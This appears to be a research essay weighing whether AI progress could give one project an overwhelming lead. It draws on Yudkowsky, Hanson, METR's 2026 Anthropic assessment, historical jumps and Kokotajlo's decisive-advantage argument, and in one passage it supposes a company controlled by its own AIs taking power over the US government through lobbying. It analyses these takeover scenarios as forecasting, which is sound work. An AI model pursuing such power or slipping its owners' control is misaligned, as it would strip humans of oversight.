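Yudkowsky's use of the case has its own weaknesses. He picked AlphaGo Zero because it was striking, and the calculation assumes that the ordinary advances were recorded too. If 20 typical advances from the tail went unrecorded, the index after one huge advance should be 1.22 instead of 1.04.

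AlphaGo Zero also may not have been a huge advance in ideas. When Epoch AI measured the growth of computing power in AI training, it excluded AlphaGo Zero and a sister program as outliers because they had used so much. Most of that computing power went to simulating games, which provides unlimited practice in Go but not in most other work. AI Impacts raised a similar doubt about AlphaZero, a successor that learned several games. AlphaZero may have been a jump in the ability to play many games with one system, but AI Impacts hadn't checked whether anyone had been trying hard to improve that ability. If nobody had, the jump would be weak evidence about where others might occur.

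### AI that improves AI

Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but none let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve the abilities that produced them. Yudkowsky thinks this difference makes the past growth of human civilization a poor guide to AI.

He illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, a rate that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

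For AI, *k* is the return on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. If it is well below 1, each round of self-improvement achieves less than the one before, and progress stalls. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a view that Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson. If it is far above 1 and the gains come quickly, the first AI to cross the threshold could gain a large lead by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers.

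Yudkowsky supports the last possibility with a thought experiment about computer chips. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9, the third 4.5, and so on, so the total time for any number of doublings would never exceed 36 months. He uses this to argue that we shouldn't expect a trend produced by researchers working at a constant speed to continue unchanged once the researchers speed up. He doesn't offer it as a forecast, since physical limits and slow factories would interfere.

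The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasting in 1976. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. But after the American central bank began accepting more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers adjusted their expectations, so the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky wants a model of the causes of progress for the same reason. He objects to treating AI's growth curve as a random draw from past ones.

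Hanson relies on a different lesson, from psychology. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than by imagining this year's shopping in detail. He warns that people always find reasons why the present case is an exception, and argues that they should show a new theory works on familiar cases before applying it to distant ones.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's 2023 post, argues that this approach has no rule for deciding when a trend applies. It points out that nobody would use the history of economic transitions to predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York. Hanson answered that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates. AI Impacts takes a position close to Hanson's. It argues that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, and it asks for quantitative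 evidence that AI's feedback loop is unusual.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

Some of that evidence now exists. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

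METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

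METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached these conclusions.

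A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from one to the other:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
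2. Finding software improvements takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If the two inputs matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace for several months therefore takes more, perhaps 10 times.

This agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. It also shows how strongly diminishing returns and limited experiments slow progress. If making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the rate of progress, *k* is much lower than the tenfold figure alone would suggest. Cotra nonetheless thinks the gains could compound very rapidly, because each improvement in AI speeds up the researchers again.

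The cause of the acceleration is still disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of notes begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to explain that speed-up. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and looks similar, so it might be a delayed effect of the same kind of training. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the early acceleration, but it attributes most of the current speed-up to AI.

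If nostalgebraist is right, the data bear less on self-improvement and more on lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes from a few large innovations. One new training method would have doubled the rate of progress at two companies. That would be a large advance by most standards, but one that a rival eventually matched.

### Larger advances or faster ones

METR measured the rate of progress, which can rise without any single advance getting larger. The best candidate for a large single advance is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported that the model was 5.8 points above the earlier trend in the company's index. That trend was 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of trend on tests of hacking ability.

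Five months of progress is a lot for one model. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the year to October 2026, so the jump would account for roughly a fifth of that progress. But a new model combines many changes to its data, design and training, and often also uses more computing power, so its largest single innovation could be much smaller than the jump.

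The jump also fails to explain the rest of the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, because they continue to climb at the faster rate. He acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue for that view. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph and found that a jump matches it well if the slope after Mythos is also about 1.6 times as steep as before. The graph has too few models and too wide margins of error to settle how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

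Faster research makes very large advances more frequent, even if the distribution of advance sizes stays the same. Suppose a field begins to make twice as many advances a year. With a tail index of 1.5, the largest advance of the year will typically be about 1.6 times as large as before, though its share of the year's progress will fall by about a fifth. With an index of 0.7, it will be about 2.7 times as large and its share will hardly change. So AI can increase the chance of a huge advance in a given year without making progress lumpier.

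METR's findings therefore support Yudkowsky's warning about rates. If AI is behind most of the acceleration, the pace of unaided human researchers is already no longer a reliable guide to the pace of AI. The sizes of past advances may be a more reliable guide, because they depend partly on the problem itself. A better way of training a network helps by about the same amount whether a person or a machine discovers it.

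People still seem to have most of the important ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that this might soon change. AI mostly helps researchers write code and run experiments faster, but this has limits. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled how the other parts of an engineer's job restrict the gains from faster coding, though some of his colleagues disagree with him. If those parts take half of the engineer's time and none can be skipped, even instantaneous coding can only double the engineer's output.

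The record of human innovation will become a weaker guide if AI starts choosing research directions. AI might find large ideas that people have missed, or work through thousands of small ones that people never had time to try. Outsiders might not be able to tell which had happened, since a company that made a thousand small improvements in private and released them in one model would appear to have made a single leap. METR saw internal estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress that might help distinguish the two, but the company redacted them.

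## From a large advance to an overwhelming lead

An AI project that makes an unusually large advance won't necessarily get far ahead of everyone else, and a project might get far ahead without one. Hanson's argument closely links large advances to overwhelming leads, as does AI Impacts, which holds that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity.

### What else an advance needs

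A large advance gives its owner an overwhelming lead only if it improves many abilities, because power depends on many of them. A project that suddenly becomes far better than anyone else at writing software still needs money, computers, allies and good judgment about people.

Training a language model improves many abilities at once, so broad advances may be less rare in AI than elsewhere. The gains are uneven, however. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder, because it can take a long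 time to find out whether the choice was good.

The owner also has to keep rivals from copying the advance. A very large advance isn't always easier to protect, because it may come from one simple idea, which a single employee can take to a competitor much more easily than a thousand small tricks. Rivals also learn that the result is possible just by seeing it.

Finally, the owner has to turn the advance into power before rivals catch up. This is easier with AI, because a company that has trained one system can run many copies at little extra cost. AI Impacts doubts that copying creates a jump by itself, because new software usually replaces slightly worse software that was already running on the same machines. But it accepts that copying could amplify a jump with another cause.

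Other people can resist, too. Hanson points out that even the most powerful organizations usually look for broad support before they act. Anyone who seizes other people's property has to worry about becoming the next target.

### Hanson's estimate

In the same 2023 essay, Hanson put the probability of a disastrous local takeoff at much less than 1 percent. He argued that very lumpy advances are rare, that technologies that improve a broad range of abilities are rare, and that powerful technologies seldom stay secret within one project for long. A technology that meets all three conditions should be rarer still. He also doubted that a capable AI would naturally become an agent with its own goals, that its goals would change radically as it grew, and that owners who tested and monitored it heavily would fail to notice.

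Hanson's doubts about goals and monitoring concern whether people would lose control of the AI. A project could gain an overwhelming lead without losing control of its AI, so the chance of such a lead should be higher than Hanson's figure for the whole scenario.

Multiplying small probabilities also gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. One reader of the essay objected that lumpiness and breadth probably go together, since an AI that became good at improving itself would make fast progress. The invented numbers in the table show how much this matters. In every row, 5 percent of technologies involve a very lumpy advance.

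| Assumption | Share of lumpy advances that are broad | Share of those that stay secret | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conditions are independent | 5% | 5% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Lumpy advances are often broad | 50% | 5% | 1 in 800 |
| Lumpy advances are often broad, and those often stay secret | 50% | 30% | 1 in 133 |
| Every lumpy advance is broad and stays secret | 100% | 100% | 1 in 20 |

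The chance rises sixtyfold from the first row to the third, although lumpy advances don't become more common. The chance can never exceed 1 in 20, because lumpy advances are no more common than that. Correlation can also work in Hanson's favour, because the chance is lower than it would be under independence if the lumpiest advances are simple ideas that leak easily.

Hanson's figure for the whole scenario can hold even if its conditions are substantially correlated. If each of his three further conditions has a 50% chance of being met and they are independent, the 1 in 133 in the third row falls to about 1 in 1,100. An equally low estimate for an overwhelming lead alone would be much less secure.

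### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had a weapon that AI Impacts estimates was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. This is the most direct test of whether a huge advance is enough for an overwhelming lead.

The United States' monopoly on nuclear weapons did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders refused an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Soviet-aligned communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces closed the land routes to West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans and their allies responded mainly by flying in supplies.

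Whether a lead is overwhelming depends on what its holder could do, so American restraint doesn't settle whether the American lead was overwhelming. But American officers doubted that they could win quickly. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to force a surrender by itself or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

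One reason was that the Americans were slow to turn the advance into weapons. They had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, none of them assembled. The bomb was also a narrow advance. It let one aircraft destroy a city, but it did not help anyone occupy territory, catch spies or build more bombs.

Secrecy also failed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied its design. Even with this help, the Soviet Union needed four years, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors. An AI company's rivals similarly need chips and data centres. But a trained AI is a computer file, so a thief who already has enough computers could use it almost at once.

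The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month.

The American nuclear monopoly might have become decisive if it had lasted longer. The United States had about 170 bombs in 1949 and about 300 a year later. Even four years was too short to build a force that could have defeated the Soviet Union on its own. A lead of a few months could be worth more if its holder needed only weeks to use it. Whether an AI project could move that fast depends on how much of the work is research and hacking, which software can do quickly, and how much is building factories or persuading governments.

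### The other record-breaking events

AI Impacts found nine other events with large, robust jumps ahead of earlier trends. None gave its owner lasting dominance over the rest of the world.

| Event | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Egypt soon built taller pyramids and kept the height record for thousands of years, with no obvious gain in power |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | No longer ship appeared for 41 years, but it lost money |
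| First transatlantic cable, 1858 | It stopped working within weeks |
| Second working transatlantic cable, 1866 | A rival French cable opened in 1869 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Germany lost the war eight months after first using it |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Neither the crew nor the aircraft's maker came to dominate aviation |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | The Golden Gate Bridge had a longer span by 1937 |
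| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | The United States flew one over a similar range in 1958 and soon had more in service |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Other laboratories reproduced it within weeks, and new materials beat its record in 1988 |

The telegraph comes closest to an exception. British companies still owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea cables in the early 1890s, and when the First World War began, Britain cut Germany's cables and forced it to use routes that the British could tap. But this position did not come from the 1866 cable alone. British firms had spent decades building cable factories and ships, and they controlled much of the trade in gutta-percha, the natural latex that insulated the cables.

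These cases show that a jump of a hundred years or more does not guarantee world dominance, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a broad and secret advance would lead to it. Most of the ten events improved a single feature, such as height or speed. Even if we treat them as a random sample, the fact that none of the ten led to world dominance is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 percent.

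A large advance can reduce its owner's lead. Britain had the world's biggest fleet of battleships when it launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The new ship was so much better that it made all older battleships outdated, including Britain's own. Germany was then only a few dreadnoughts behind, and it began building its own the next year.

### Leads without large advances

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts survey, argued in 2019 that one project could gain an overwhelming lead even if progress were continuous and many projects shared in it. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the industrial revolution but move ten to a hundred times faster. In that case, he saw at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would become able to dominate the world.

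Kokotajlo compared countries' military strength to chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 90 percent of the time. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that advantage over the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by about 1860. Many ordinary advances accumulate over thirty years, so an advantage that large doesn't require any single huge one. If progress became ten times as fast, the same amount of progress would take three years, and at a hundred times the speed it would take less than four months.

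One reader doubted that a thirty-year lead would have been enough. The reader argued that if the Germany of 1939 had fought the Europe of 1910, German tanks would have run out of fuel because the economy of 1910 could not have supplied it. The reader also argued that the United States had roughly the technological lead Kokotajlo described when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001, since most serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989. In the reader's view, the invasion was still a political defeat.

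Kokotajlo also answered Hanson's question of how a small project could out-innovate everyone else combined. In his model it doesn't need to, because every project can use all public ideas as well as its own secret ones. For example, there might be 1,000 public ideas, a leader with 100 secret ones, and twenty rivals with 50 secret ones each, with no overlap. Together the rivals have ten times as many secret ideas as the leader, but the leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival only 1,050.

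Christiano objected that companies pay to use one another's private technology. If the twenty rivals in this example traded all their secrets, each could use 2,000 ideas, and the leader would fall far behind unless it traded too. He added that a project that refuses to sell anything has less money for research. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government could support a secretive project for several years.

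Another reader suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI while hiding how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies now do this on a large scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion. A company can therefore keep its methods secret and still earn revenue to help fund its growth, which weakens Hanson's claim that isolation puts a project at a disadvantage.

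Kokotajlo himself found what he considered the most serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. The difference is easiest to see with numbers:

1. If the world produces 10 ideas a year, a thirty-year lead is 300 ideas and a three-year lead is 30.
2. When progress becomes ten times as fast, the world produces 100 ideas a year. A three-year lead is now worth 300 ideas, which is why Kokotajlo thought three years would be enough.
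3. But a project that was three years ahead before the speed-up has only 30 ideas that others lack. At the new pace, rivals need less than four months to produce that many, so the project must find and keep another 270 to stay three years ahead.

He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second remains three seconds behind. If most ideas are public, the projects are more like cars with a strong wind behind them. The wind speeds up both equally, so the distance between them hardly grows and the time between them shrinks.

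If AI doubles the leader's research pace and a rival six months behind reaches the same point six months later, the rival stays six months behind, but the gap in ability doubles. For the lead in time to grow, something has to help the leader more than its followers. Kokotajlo suggested several possibilities, including attracting more talent and investment, collecting more data from users, and lobbying for rules that slow competitors. He still thought a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain an overwhelming lead.

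Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates. His doubts were about companies, which start much smaller. Another reader pointed out in 2019 that an AI project spending $1 billion a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would need about seventeen doublings to match it. Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion is roughly one part in 1,800 of world output, so it would need about eleven doublings.

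Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to who can take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and controlled the Aztec capital within three years. Better weapons helped him, but so did smallpox and many thousands of local allies. His success is therefore stronger evidence that a small group can take control of a large society than that technology alone is enough. Kokotajlo imagined a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AIs, gaining power over the American government through lobbying and activism instead of war. Such a company would not need to outgrow the world economy first.

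### What a lead in time is worth

The value of a lead in time depends on how fast the technology is improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours.

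Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a project with a lead of *t* months would have a time horizon 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long as its rival's.

| Lead | Doublings | Gap in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
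| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times |
| 10 years | 33 | 10 billion times |
| 100 years | 333 | a 1 followed by 100 zeros |

AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate only if it is worth at least ten years of progress. At the current pace, a ten-year jump would take an AI from doing one-hour tasks to doing tasks that take a person more than a million years. No realistic advance in AI could qualify, although one worth a single year might matter a great deal. We therefore can't use the survey's frequencies of ten-year and hundred-year jumps to estimate how often AI will make jumps large enough to worry about.

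The most dramatic jumps in the survey look smaller under the same conversion. The first nuclear weapons released over 2,000 times as much energy per unit of weight as the best earlier explosives, which is about eleven doublings. An equally large AI advance would be only about three years and four months ahead of METR's trend. One that matched the Pyramid of Djoser's nearly fivefold increase in height would be about eight months ahead.

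A threefold gap in task length doesn't make a project three times as powerful, because a rival whose AI can manage only eight-hour tasks can often split a 24-hour task into parts or have people check the work along the way. Equal multiples of task length also don't always mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, equal multiples were close to equal steps, so treating them as equal is more reasonable for today's models, which handle much longer tasks.

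The doubling time seems fairly solid for METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. However, an error in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 percent change in the doubling time would put the gap from a one-year lead between about 8 and 13 times. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which is a possible source of bias.

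Progress may not be this fast on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks on which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubled only once a year, a project with a six-month lead could complete tasks 1.4 times as long as its rival could, instead of 3.2 times. But Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and his critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead.

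### How far rivals trail the leader

The leading companies' public models are very close in ability. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, and Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February.

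Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days after the best proprietary models they reached the same scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the best American models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

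The gap is wider in hacking, which contributes more to power than many other abilities do because it can be used to steal secrets or disable equipment. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as proprietary models had six or seven months earlier.

The last column of the table shows the gap in task length that each delay would imply at METR's doubling time. These figures are rough because the delays come from tests other than METR's.

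| Comparison | Delay | Equivalent gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, best public models | none | none | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best proprietary models | 93 days | 1.8 times | Raschka |
| Chinese open-weight models and the best American ones | 4 months | 2.2 times | Tom's Hardware |
| Amazon Ergo and the best proprietary models | 177 days | 3.1 times | Raschka |
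| Best open-weight and proprietary models at hacking | 6–7 months | 3.2–3.8 times | Barry |

Gaps of this size are commercially useful, but they are far smaller than the thirty-year differences in Kokotajlo's examples. At least two companies are level at the top, so the public models provide no evidence that anyone has an overwhelming lead. The exact delays depend on the tests used. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

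Unreleased models are a bigger source of uncertainty. All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but a company's own researchers may be using better ones. When METR studied Anthropic, the company said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that its rivals don't, but they may have secrets of their own.

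A tie between public models can therefore hide a lead. If one company's best internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and its rival's is only one month ahead, the first company leads by three months. At METR's doubling time, its AI could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's. If the company also uses that AI for research, the gap in ability could keep growing for months before either releases a new model.
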